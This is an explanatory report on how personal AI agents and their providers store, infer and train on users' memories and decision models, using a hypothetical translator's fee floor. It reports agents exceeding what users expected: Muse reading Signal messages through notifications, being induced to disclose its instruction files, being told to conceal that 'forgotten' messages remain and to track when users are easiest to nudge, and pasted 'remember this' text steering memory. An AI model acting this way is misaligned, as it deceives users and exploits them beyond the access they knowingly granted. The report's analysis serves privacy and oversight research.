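# Access by AI providers to the personal agents, memories and decision models of their users

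## The provider's position between a user and a personal agent

A personal agent is an AI system that stores information about its user, connects to the user's accounts and acts on the user's behalf. It differs from a chatbot mainly because it keeps working when nobody is talking to it. For example, it can go through the morning's email, draft replies and hold them until the user approves. The provider is the company that operates the agent and the servers it runs on.

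An agent that acts for someone has to predict what that person would want, and over time it builds a decision model, which is any stored or inferred representation that predicts how a particular person will choose. It may be written notes, a profile or the weights of a trained model. Much of it is stored in the agent's memory, meaning the information about a user that the agent keeps between sessions, whether or not the user can see it. A good decision model lets an agent choose well on someone's behalf, but a seller, an employer or a negotiating partner could also use it to learn where that person gives way. Misuse here means using a person's data or decision model against their interests or beyond the purpose for which they gave it.

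Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Anthropic introduced Claude Duet on 21 October through a waitlist for paying subscribers in the United States, and Google offers Gemini Spark. Agents of this kind run largely in the provider's cloud, so it makes no difference which phone or laptop the user uses, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026).

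Hanneke, a hypothetical freelance translator, asks for 14 cents a word. From her correspondence, her agent has inferred and stored that she will accept 9 cents if a client holds out, and that after about eleven at night she stops comparing offers and takes the one in front of her. She never told the agent either fact, though a patient colleague with access to her inbox could have worked them out. A client who knew both could pay up to 5 cents less per word and would know to send the offer late at night.

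### The path of one request

Suppose an agency writes to Hanneke about a large contract, and she types into her phone, "Reply to them and get me decent terms." The steps below combine what the providers have published about their products, which differ in detail. At each step, some machine holds her data unencrypted.

1. The phone. Her message is plain text in the app. The app encrypts it for the journey, which keeps out whoever runs the café's wifi, but the provider's server is the other end of that encrypted connection and decrypts the message on arrival.

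2. The agent's computer. Each agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others on the same hardware. Muse's machine holds the agent, the person's data and the credentials for every service the person connects, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. Dots and Duet have cloud machines of their own.

3. Memory. The agent looks up what it has stored about agencies, fees and Hanneke. OpenAI describes a background process for ChatGPT, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on many past conversations and synthesises a memory from them. Duet starts with a stock of such material, since it carries over the memory and connected apps from the user's existing Claude account, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent*. Hanneke's 9-cent floor may exist as an explicit statement only at this point, because no single email of hers contains it.

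4. The connected accounts. The agent fetches the agency's email and the earlier threads, which arrive as plain text. Providers take more care with passwords. Duet's users type them into a form that encrypts them and sends them directly to a browser in the cloud, and a separate service adds sign-in tokens to requests for connected apps, as Help Net Security explains in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). This keeps the password away from the model, which a malicious web page might trick. The cloud browser still needs the password in the clear to enter it on a login page, and Hanneke does not run that browser.

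5. The model. Her request, the relevant memories and the emails go to the language model together, and the model computes on readable text. Muse's virtual machine is private to each person by design, but Meta can by default use the queries that people make to its models, unless they switch this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

6. The outgoing check. Before Muse can send anything to the internet, a second agent called Sentinel has to approve it or ask the user. Duet has a classifier that looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. A filter that inspects the content of a message has to read it.

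7. The records. The reply goes to the agency, and a confirmation goes back to the phone. A copy stays in Hanneke's sent folder, and the agent keeps its own record of what it did and what she approved. Providers may log traffic as well: for the cloud version of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data policies* describe a proxy that handles all outbound traffic for audit logging and abuse prevention.

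Hanneke controls only the phone. The agency's mail server and her own mail company each hold part of the exchange, and the provider holds all of it. Providers encrypt what they store, which protects it if a disk is stolen, but the provider usually has the key and can still read the data.

Much of this also happens without a request. Duet can check a user's accounts every few hours, The Indian Express reported. In what OpenAI calls proactive research, a Dot reviews at regular intervals what it has stored about the user, earlier conversations and the resources it can reach, and looks for ways to be useful, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. A Dot can only read in this mode. This prevents unwanted actions but does not reduce what the provider's machines process while Hanneke is asleep.

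Withdrawing access does not delete the data already collected. If a user disconnects her email from Duet, the agent stops fetching new messages but keeps what it has already put in memory until she deletes the history or resets the memory. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, a user can ask a Dot not to use certain information but cannot delete an individual memory. She has to delete the whole Dot to clear the retained context, as Hanneke would to remove the 9 cents.

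### Who is best placed to misuse a decision model

The argument that the provider is the party most likely to misuse a decision model is based on opportunity. To exploit Hanneke's model, a party needs access to it, the skill to make money from it and a reason to do so. The party also runs less risk if she is unlikely to notice. The table gives rough judgements of how the candidates compare on these counts.

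| Possible misuser | Access | Skill | Financial motive | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Continuous, across memory and all connected accounts | High | Depends on how it earns its money | Low |
| Thief | Brief, after a break-in | Varies; cards and passwords are easier to sell | High | Fairly high once money goes missing |
| Connected app | Continuous, but mostly limited to its own service | High at large companies | Depends on the company | Low |
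| Other user, such as a client | Only what the agent reveals | Modest | High in a negotiation | Moderate |
| Government | On demand, usually through the provider | High | Slight | Varies with the secrecy of the order |

A personal agent's ordinary work includes predicting what its user, Hanneke, would accept, so the provider already has that ability. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI's promise that a Dot will present its work "the way you would do it". The provider could exploit Hanneke by using the same predictions for a different purpose, without any new research.

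As for motive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that there is no advertising within Muse but that the company is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in additional revenue. OpenAI is in advanced talks with payment processors about extending what Dots can do, and TechCrunch, as relayed by Chaco Prensa, saw a possible source of income in an assistant that spends money. Suppose a provider took a commission from translation agencies whenever an agent closed a contract. It would then earn more if Hanneke's agent showed her a partner agency's offer at 11.40 at night than if it showed her three competing offers at ten the next morning. (Advertising, where a provider has it, adds a further motive.)

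She would have trouble noticing this, unlike a theft from her account, because she would see an acceptable offer from a real agency and never see the better offers she might have had. Meta says that Muse shows people a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. That would help her catch an agent that sent the wrong email, but a query that somebody at the company ran over stored memories would not be an action of the agent, so the trail might not include it.

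Each of the other parties lacks either full access or a motive. A client has the strongest motive to learn Hanneke's floor, but has to infer it from her replies or trick her agent into revealing it. Her mail company can read the old negotiations, but not the instructions she gives her agent or the conclusions the agent has drawn from them. Courts and governments have little interest in her fee, but they can obtain a considerable amount of data, mostly through the provider. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Arnold & Porter. In February 2026 another federal judge held that 31 documents a defendant had made with a consumer AI tool were not privileged, and found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality given the tool's privacy policy. A thief who breaks into the provider's servers also depends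 on what the provider holds in readable form. An arrangement that really prevented the provider from reading users' data would therefore also limit what courts, governments and thieves could get through it.

Most of the safeguards in the previous section's data path protect against instructions hidden in web pages, other people's agents and an agent that leaks a card number, rather than against the provider. This is sensible, since such attacks are probably more frequent and a thief is more likely than the provider to commit plain fraud. The argument about the provider is strongest for misuse that is harder to notice, where someone uses a prediction of Hanneke's behaviour to get her to accept a worse deal.

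### The case for trusting the provider

A provider's ability to misuse data from a personal agent is a reason to ask for safeguards, but it is not evidence of misuse. A bank can see which customers are short of money at the end of the month, but that alone doesn't show that it raises their charges. *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Meta technically could look inside users' virtual machines, but describes no case in which it did.

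Providers also have a lot to lose from misusing their access. An agent works best when its user connects email, calendar and bank accounts, and users can refuse or revoke access to each of these. One proven case of a provider selling its users' reservation prices could make users across the whole product unwilling to connect their accounts. Meta seems to take this risk seriously, since it has announced a version of Muse that would lock out the company itself.

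Subscriptions also give providers a reason to keep agents loyal to their users. Muse has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, and Duet is available only to paying Claude subscribers. A translator whose agent gets her better contracts will presumably keep paying for it. The strength of this incentive depends on the product. Wang expects the free tier of Muse to be enough for the vast majority of users and describes the subscriptions as a way to help cover computing costs, so most Muse users will not be paying Meta.

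If Hanneke translates 400,000 words a year, the gap between her asking price and her floor comes to €20,000. A provider that could capture a tenth of that would make €2,000, compared with $240 a year from a $20 monthly subscription. These figures are invented, and the provider could collect the money only if agencies were willing to pay, but the example suggests that a subscription alone does not make honesty more profitable. The risk of losing all its subscribers at once might do so.

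Legal liability is another deterrent. OpenAI states that it never sells users' data and does not share their conversations with advertisers or marketing partners. Meta states that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data in their virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. These promises are specific enough that they could be proved false if broken, and the litigation that exposes users' records can also expose a company's internal messages. A deliberate scheme would also need engineers to build it and business partners to pay for it, and any of them could disclose it.

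This last point is the best reply to the claim that the provider would not be caught, and the disagreement depends largely on it. Reputation and liability deter a company only in proportion to the chance of discovery. That chance is decent for a planned scheme with many participants, but much lower for a single curious employee, or for a recommendation system that somebody has set to maximise completed bookings and that settles on late evenings without anyone choosing them. The lack of a known scandal is weak evidence so far, because Muse, the first of the three agents launched that autumn, reached the public only in September 2026. The provider seems to be the party best placed to misuse a decision model, but how likely it is to do so depends on the company and on what restrains it.

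### Three questions and two kinds of limit

Three questions about providers are often conflated, though their answers can differ: can the provider read the data, is it allowed to, and would it gain by doing so? In the case of Muse, Meta can read what is in a user's virtual machine. Its own policies do not allow it to look there, but by default they allow it to use the queries that reach its models. Whether it would gain depends on commercial plans it has not settled. A reassuring answer to one question may not settle the others, since a company with no right to read Hanneke's notes, for example, may still profit from them.

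The restraints on a provider differ in the same way. A policy limit is one that the provider promises to observe but could technically break. Meta's rule against looking inside virtual machines is a policy limit, according to remarks that David Singleton, its vice president of engineering for consumer products, made to Wired and SiliconANGLE reported. A technical limit holds, within stated assumptions, even if the provider wants to break it. In September Meta promised one for later in 2026. In its planned Confidential VM, a key that only the user holds would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations with Muse, "so not even Meta can access it". The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

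Some restrictions that look technical are only policy limits for the provider. The isolation between two users' virtual machines is a real barrier to another user's agent, but the provider administers both machines. Deletion is a similar case. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers of its API, the interface through which businesses build on its models, that it will not keep their prompts and responses after processing a request, or make them available to its staff for review. That is a much stronger promise than Hanneke gets with a consumer agent. But OpenAI's servers still process each prompt before discarding it, and the promise alone gives customers no way to check that the servers discarded it.

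A provider that changed its mind could get around a policy limit by issuing new terms of service or using an employee with the right permissions, but to get around a technical limit it would have to defeat the mechanism itself. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which sets out Meta's requirements for a confidential cloud service for WhatsApp, lists Meta among the parties that the system must prevent from reading users' data during processing. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and confidential hardware give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone.

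The phrase "within stated assumptions" is important in that definition. The chip must be properly designed, and the software inside the protected area must be the software the user believes is there. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, and a personal agent's updates come from the provider.

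## How an agent builds and stores a model of its user's decisions

To produce the note of Hanneke's 9-cent floor, a program had to collect her emails, pick out the facts in them, draw a conclusion from several of those facts and save it. It also has to put the note in the language model's input when the next agency writes. Providers keep many details of their memory systems private, and the designs differ, but most include some version of these steps.

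### From old messages to a prediction

The agent builds the model from its conversations with the user and the data it retrieves from the user's connected accounts. For Hanneke, this could include four years of negotiations with agencies, with the time of every message. The agent can also record which of its drafts she approved, which she rewrote and how long she took over each.

A language model then reads this material and extracts short statements, such as "quoted 14 cents on 3 March, accepted 9.5 cents on 5 March". Users can ask an agent to remember something, but the system selects most of the facts without a request. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, cites an earlier finding that users had initiated only 4% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. Of all the entries, 28% contained personal information.

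Inference adds claims that neither Hanneke nor her clients wrote. Suppose the agent finds 12 negotiations in which the client refused to raise its offer, and in nine of them she accepted between 9 and 10 cents. The model can replace all 12 with one line about the lowest rate she accepts, which is easy to use but omits the circumstances. If six of those nine contracts fell in the winter when she was paying for a new boiler, the line may reflect that expense more than her usual minimum.

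The simplest way to store such notes is in text files or database entries. Microsoft's *Memora*, a memory framework for agents that work on long tasks, stores detailed content separately from a lighter index that the agent uses to find it. Deleting a memory in such a design would mean removing both parts, since removing only the index entry would make the memory harder to find but leave its content on the disk. A provider could also store what it learns in the weights of a model trained on the user. A fact in the weights has no single location, so removing it means retraining or editing the model.

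The last step is retrieval. A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context, meaning the input for the current request, and several years of notes would crowd out everything else. The system therefore selects a few. A common method converts each note and each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a request *q* and a note *n*, the system computes

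cos(*q*, *n*) = (*q* · *n*) / (|*q*| |*n*|)

and puts the notes with the highest scores into the context. An agency's email about rates would bring up the notes on Hanneke's fees and leave out her sister's birthday.

The language model can now estimate the probability that Hanneke accepts, given the offer, the hour and the notes. It learned in training how freelancers generally bargain, so the notes only need to cover what is particular to her. A decision model of this kind may therefore take up only a few pages of plain text, and a copy of those pages would also work with another company's language model.

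### Muse's pages on its users and the people they know

Outsiders have described the memory of Meta's Muse in more detail than that of any other agent. In early October 2026, WIRED published instructions that Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained by asking Muse in an ordinary chat to copy and share its software files. The instructions include an hourly process that can create "a page for every person in the user's life", according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*. This covers family, partners, friends, colleagues and even people the user only follows.

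IT之家's *Meta 的 AI 助手 Muse 被曝可深度分析用户社交关系，并为每位联系人建立个人档案*, a Chinese account of the WIRED article, gives a fuller list of what goes on these pages. Each page can have sections for facts, shared history, the relationship, common ground, unfinished business and ways to strengthen the relationship. The facts include where a person lives, what they do and subjects that keep coming up, such as a move or a joint savings goal. The history might include a trip in March or a quarrel since settled. The relationship section is supposed to record how close the two people are, what their relationship rests on and what it seems to need now. Few people write down what a relationship needs, so the agent has to infer it.

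The pages start sparse and fill up over time. Muse must rely on the evidence it has, and under its instructions an invented detail is worse than a gap. This rule is sensible, but it leaves plenty of room for inference, because a conclusion drawn from real messages is also based on evidence.

The records on users are closer to a decision model. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) analyses instructions for Muse to update its pages on the user and their contacts every hour and examine the day's conversations every night. Muse is meant to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to note "tensions and alliances" among the people they know. It also identifies which kinds of prompts from the assistant work best on a user. One example in the instructions reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

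TIME presents that sentence as a sample for the agent to follow, not as a record of a real person. It contains a condition (after ten in the evening), an action by the agent (a short nudge) and the user's response, which is all a small decision model needs. Hanneke's habit of taking the first offer after eleven at night would fit the same template.

The instructions are evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but how much it stores depends on the user. When the Tom's Guide reporter asked her Muse what it had stored about her, it listed her job, her home town and her three children who play soccer. It had no names for anyone outside her household. She had connected few of her accounts, and an agent with access to several years of someone's email would have far more information.

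Meta's spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to users, including what they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful. Another spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told WIRED that any useful agent needs context about its user and the people around them. With that context, Muse can recognise that an invoice comes from the plumber who repaired the bathroom, or remember which flowers the user's spouse likes. He said the information comes from public sources and what users decide to share.

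This defence is fair for the pages on contacts, since an assistant needs to remember people such as the user's plumber. It is less convincing for the notes on nudges, because an assistant can recognise the plumber from a name, a trade and a past job without noting when someone is easiest to persuade. Such a note could still serve the user, for instance by helping the assistant time a reminder about a tax return so that she acts on it. The product also involves some inference about what a user will accept, since Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate for people, sell a car for more or lower a bill.

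Other assistants also have memory, but Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told WIRED that Muse emphasizes relationships and individual contacts noticeably more than its rivals do. According to IT之家, she also said that such products encourage people to add data much more than to remove it.

The people on the pages have even less control, because only the user who installed Muse can delete what it has stored about them, as Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026) points out. In a help centre notice, Meta tells non-users that other people may provide information about them through connected apps or through texts, images and documents. TecnoAndroid's *Meta Muse crea schede su amici e colleghi, anche senza consenso* quotes this notice and adds that an American user's Muse can store data on Europeans even though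 Meta has not launched the service in Europe.

Hanneke's negotiations show why this matters for a decision model. If the project manager at an agency uses Muse, his agent may have a page on her, with the fees she accepted and the offers she turned down. She could refuse every personal agent on the market and a provider would still have a partial model of how she bargains. (There is no evidence that Meta combines such pages into a single profile of each non-user, and the page would sit in the manager's own virtual machine.)

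### Signal messages and unexplained bank balances

The quality of a decision model depends on what the agent collects, and users may not realise how much its permissions let it access. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the agent's early mishaps, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. She had not connected Signal to it and did not recall being asked about it.

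To reproduce this access, Reuters and staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications, which it had permission to see from its initial setup. On an Apple laptop, it combined the screenshot function with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

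Muse did not need to break Signal's encryption in either case, because end-to-end encryption protects a message only between two devices, and the recipient's device then displays it as readable text. An agent that can read the notifications or the screen can then read the message, whatever the sender expected. Roberts replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be accurate, but a person who lets an assistant see notifications is probably thinking of deliveries and calendar alerts. In the week of the report, Apple released a system update that restricted the use of its accessibility tools, which blocked this access on the Mac.

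Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts that describe other unwanted behaviour. Some Meta employees received messages about childcare they had not requested or products they had not ordered. One man, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, also received a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to somebody else.

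Meta described the cases as isolated incidents. Roberts said that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. The exact amounts do not prove that it was, because a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round one. Meta could compare the figures with other users' data, but it would probably have to look at the records it has promised to leave alone.

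If the balances were real, the isolation between users had failed. If Muse invented them, nobody's privacy suffered, but the rule against invented details evidently did not stop Muse from sending such messages. A false statement that enters an agent's notes can become the basis for later inferences, so a wrong note could cost Hanneke money even if her agent is loyal. If the agent had wrongly recorded a floor of 7 cents, it might recommend an offer that she would otherwise have refused.

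### What users can see and what deletion removes

Muse gives users unusually open access to its notes, which are text files that they can read in a file browser and export. Meta says it made the notes accessible on purpose. TIME gives the company credit for this but doubts that most users know the files are there. In other products, users cannot see part of the memory. Jarin and colleagues distinguish visible memory, which a user can open and read, from internal memory, which may influence the agent's answers without being shown to the user.

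Their audit treats the platform itself as an adversary. In this threat model, the company mainly aims to personalise its answers, but it may also store sensitive facts that users never meant to leave behind, keep them where users cannot see them, offer deletion that does not work and use the data for other purposes. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested for the first three through the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They used free accounts that had memory switched on by default.

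The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including diet, family, health, finances and passport numbers. The values were rare enough that a model was unlikely to guess them. The invented users mentioned these facts in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked the agent to remember anything. Afterwards the researchers read the agent's visible memory page, if it had one, and asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?" They also asked about each attribute separately, and tried indirect prompts that applied time pressure or set a task that required the fact.

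They ran these tests first with all memory in place, then after deleting the chat history, and finally after deleting the stored memories too. They waited 48 hours before the final tests because some providers warn that deletion takes time. They collected about 3,800 sessions in all. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgement in 99% of a sample of 500.

The table gives results for four of the agents when the invented users had not asked them to remember anything. The stored and visible columns give shares of the 83 attributes, measured after the researchers deleted the chat history. The last two columns give the shares of answers that revealed the correct fact when the researchers asked for it directly.

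| Agent | Stored | Visible to the user | Revealed before full deletion | Revealed after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT stored the most, including every financial attribute, every life event and 91% of the health attributes. Claude stored the least and kept no identifiers such as phone numbers, but it also stored every financial attribute. Across the five agents, questions about single attributes revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the 83 facts than the visible memory showed, or about 18 facts. Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. Copilot, for example, denied having a user's birth date when asked for it, then disclosed it in response to an indirect prompt.

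Deletion worked well for Gemini and Claude in this test, but it did much less to reduce how often ChatGPT and Copilot revealed the facts when asked directly. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed that an invented user had ulcerative colitis and was estranged from their parents. Replika revealed the correct fact in 13.4% of its answers. An outside audit cannot show whether such facts survived in a hidden store, in a backup the provider had not yet cleared, or somewhere else.

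The figures for a single product are probably not very stable. In a second series, the invented users pasted in emails or documents that contained phrases like "remember this", and Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9%. Because the study used two invented people and free accounts, it is better evidence that deletion can fail than of how often it fails for a typical user. It also finished before Muse, Dots and Duet appeared, so its results apply to the chatbots and not directly to those agents.

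The pasted text also raised the share of attributes that Copilot stored from 39.8% to 65.1% and the share that Claude stored from 31.3% to 47.0%, and Claude began to store email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. If Hanneke pasted a contract into her agent for a summary, a sentence in it beginning "please remember" could make the agent store her bank details as a lasting memory. An agent can also disclose stored facts to other people. When the researchers prompted Gemini, which could send emails by itself, to disclose attributes to an outside recipient, it disclosed 59 of the 83 at least once.

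These numbers are best read as the minimum a provider holds, because the researchers could count only facts that appeared on a memory page or that the agent revealed, while the company can look at its own databases.

Asking Muse to "forget" a fact does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it, although Meta cites the command as proof that people stay in control. TIME found an instruction not to mention that the original message may remain in the chat. Meta does warn users of Meta AI, its separate chatbot, that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if it came up in a recent conversation. If Hanneke deletes the note about 9 cents but the old emails and chats remain, a later run of the pipeline may reach the same conclusion.

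### How well such records predict a choice

A large store of personal facts threatens someone's bargaining position only if it helps predict what they will do. The best-known evidence that it can is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it respond as that person would to the General Social Survey (a long-running American opinion survey), a personality test and several economic games with money at stake.

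People's own answers vary, so the participants retook the tests two weeks later. On the survey, the simulations matched a person's answers about 69% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted 85%. Reading that as the share of answers the model predicted correctly considerably overstates its accuracy.

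The comparison with simpler simulations is a better guide to what private information adds. A model given only a person's demographic details, such as age, sex and political views, reached 71% on the same scale, so two hours of interview added 14 points. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people of a certain kind tend to answer, which a provider can estimate without reading anybody's email. In the economic games, which resemble a negotiation over fees more than an opinion survey does, the corresponding correlation was 0.66.

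Later work on digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, found that they predicted individuals less accurately. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The detailed personal data helped rank people relative to each other but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

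The two results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Agreement on a survey can be high because most people give the same answer to many questions, whereas a correlation measures only how well the model tells people apart. The twins were also tested on new experiments, many of them unlike the questions used to build them. Still, the later study is a good reason to doubt that a provider with extensive data on someone can predict every choice they might make.

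Hanneke's fee is easier to predict, for two reasons. Her agent has a record of her earlier negotiations with similar clients over similar work, so it does not need to infer how she negotiates from her opinions on other subjects. It can also test its predictions by sending a nudge, noting whether she responds and adjusting the next one. Muse's notes on which prompts work would be the results of such tests. Neither study measured this kind of repeated observation, so their figures could understate what an agent learns about habits. The figures are probably a better guide to decisions she has never faced before, such as whether to buy a house.

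A prediction can be worth money without being very accurate. Suppose a client gains 3 cents a word when Hanneke accepts a low offer and loses the equivalent of 3 cents a word when she walks away. If the client's guesses about when she will accept are right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. At 60%, the client gains an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 cents a word, or €2,400 over her 400,000 words a year. These numbers are invented, but a company that makes such guesses about millions of people can profit from a small edge even if it is wrong about many of them.

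## Training on user interactions

A provider that makes guesses about millions of people can improve them all at once by training its models on what people type, approve and refuse. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does better on a set of examples. Hanneke's 9-cent floor has so far been a line in her agent's notes that she can, at least in principle, delete. If the provider trains on her conversations, whatever the model learns from them becomes part of a product that other people also use.

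### From a conversation to a new model

Companies publish few details of how they turn conversations into training data, but the process generally has five stages. Suppose Hanneke's agent shows her an offer of 9.5 cents a word at 11.20 one night. It suggests she accept before the agency finds somebody else, and she does.

1. Selection. The provider leaves out customers whose contracts or settings exclude them and picks useful exchanges from the rest. Hanneke's is useful because it ends in a clear decision.

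2. De-identification. Software removes names, email addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. The remaining text may still describe a patent translator who replaced her boiler last winter and works mostly at night, and a colleague could recognise her from that.

3. Labelling. A person or another language model rates the agent's answer. Google and OpenAI both described human review of chats for training in their 2025 policies, according to King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. Hanneke's approval can also serve as a label, without anybody reading the exchange.

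4. Training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that received good ratings. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers of its own, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that scores well.

5. Release. The provider puts the new model into service, usually for all its users at once.

The score in the fourth stage largely determines what the model becomes good at. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to request *x*, reinforcement learning looks for the weights *θ* that maximise

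J(*θ*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

which is the average score when a model with those weights writes the answers. Suppose the provider gives 1 point when a user accepts a suggestion and 0 when she does not. One wording, "They may not hold this rate, so I'd accept tonight", gets acceptance 70% of the time. Another, "Two other agencies have yet to reply", gets 55%. The averages are 0.70 and 0.55, so training makes the first wording more common, although the second might have earned users more money. Nobody at the company has to want a persuasive agent for this to happen. A score based on whether users were still content a month later could favour the second wording, but it would take longer to collect and would be harder to trace to a single answer.

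### What the model can learn from Hanneke

Training on conversations can have three quite different results, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The model may memorise facts about one person. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the start of a text from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Google's Gemma models, using about a million training samples, with 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the answer. Every version with ordinary training reproduced some of its data, although newer versions did so less. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2, a small model from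 2019, invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy protection, the model could recall facts that appeared only once in the data, after 15 passes over it. A provider would probably make fewer passes over its users' chats, but Hanneke may state her rates in dozens of them.

A provider can also tune a model to one person. It could train a small set of extra weights for each user, or get much of the same effect from written notes without changing the weights. Muse works at least partly through notes. Centrum.cz's *„Pošlu ti svůj svět, pokud mi pošleš tvůj“* relays an analysis by developers from the Future Society, who persuaded the agent to export a copy of its file system. They describe a nightly "dreaming" phase in which Muse reviews what worked in recent conversations, where the interaction went wrong and what sort of person the user is becoming, then writes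 a summary of how to treat that user. In their account, users see these conclusions only indirectly, through the agent's later behaviour and suggestions. Such a summary is useful mainly for influencing or helping one person, and it disappears if she successfully resets her agent.

The third result is a model that has learned from many users what persuades people. It need not contain any facts about Hanneke. If thousands of freelancers accept low offers late in the evening, the model can learn to present such offers at that hour, and this will work on some people who signed up that morning. Removing names does not weaken this effect, because the pattern does not depend on them. In the simulation study of 1,052 Americans, most of the accuracy likewise came from knowing how people of a certain kind tend to answer. A provider that combines such general knowledge with a few private notes may need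 little information from each new user.

### What six companies' policies allowed

Whether a provider trains on conversations depends on its terms and on settings that users may never open. King and colleagues examined the May 2025 policies for the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also considered a change that Anthropic announced before the study was published. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that appeared only during sign-up or in the settings. They found 28 documents, including six for OpenAI.

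The researchers tagged passages by hand with categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and added new categories for practices such as model training. A second researcher checked each person's tagging. The team did not use language models for the tagging because they were concerned about errors. The method shows what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
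|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows accounts at ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The study concludes that all six companies train on chats by default, although its table marks Amazon as not specified. Amazon's written policies did not mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that interactions could help improve AI models. This seems a reasonable reading of the notice. It is harder to explain why the text describes Google as having no clear way to opt out and Amazon as accepting users from the age of 13, while the table shows the opposite for both.

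Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could change this to 3 or 36 months. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google separated it from the user's account and kept it for three years. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

Microsoft accepted teenagers as users but excluded their chats from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI described no separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers infer that both probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. This inference is plausible, but neither company said so.

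Only Microsoft described removing sensitive personal data and identifiers from chats before training. Anthropic and OpenAI described efforts to stop their models from disclosing personal data, but these efforts do not keep the data out of training. Chats can also reveal the circumstances behind a sensitive fact. King and colleagues give the example of a user who discloses both an HIV infection and how he acquired it when seeking advice.

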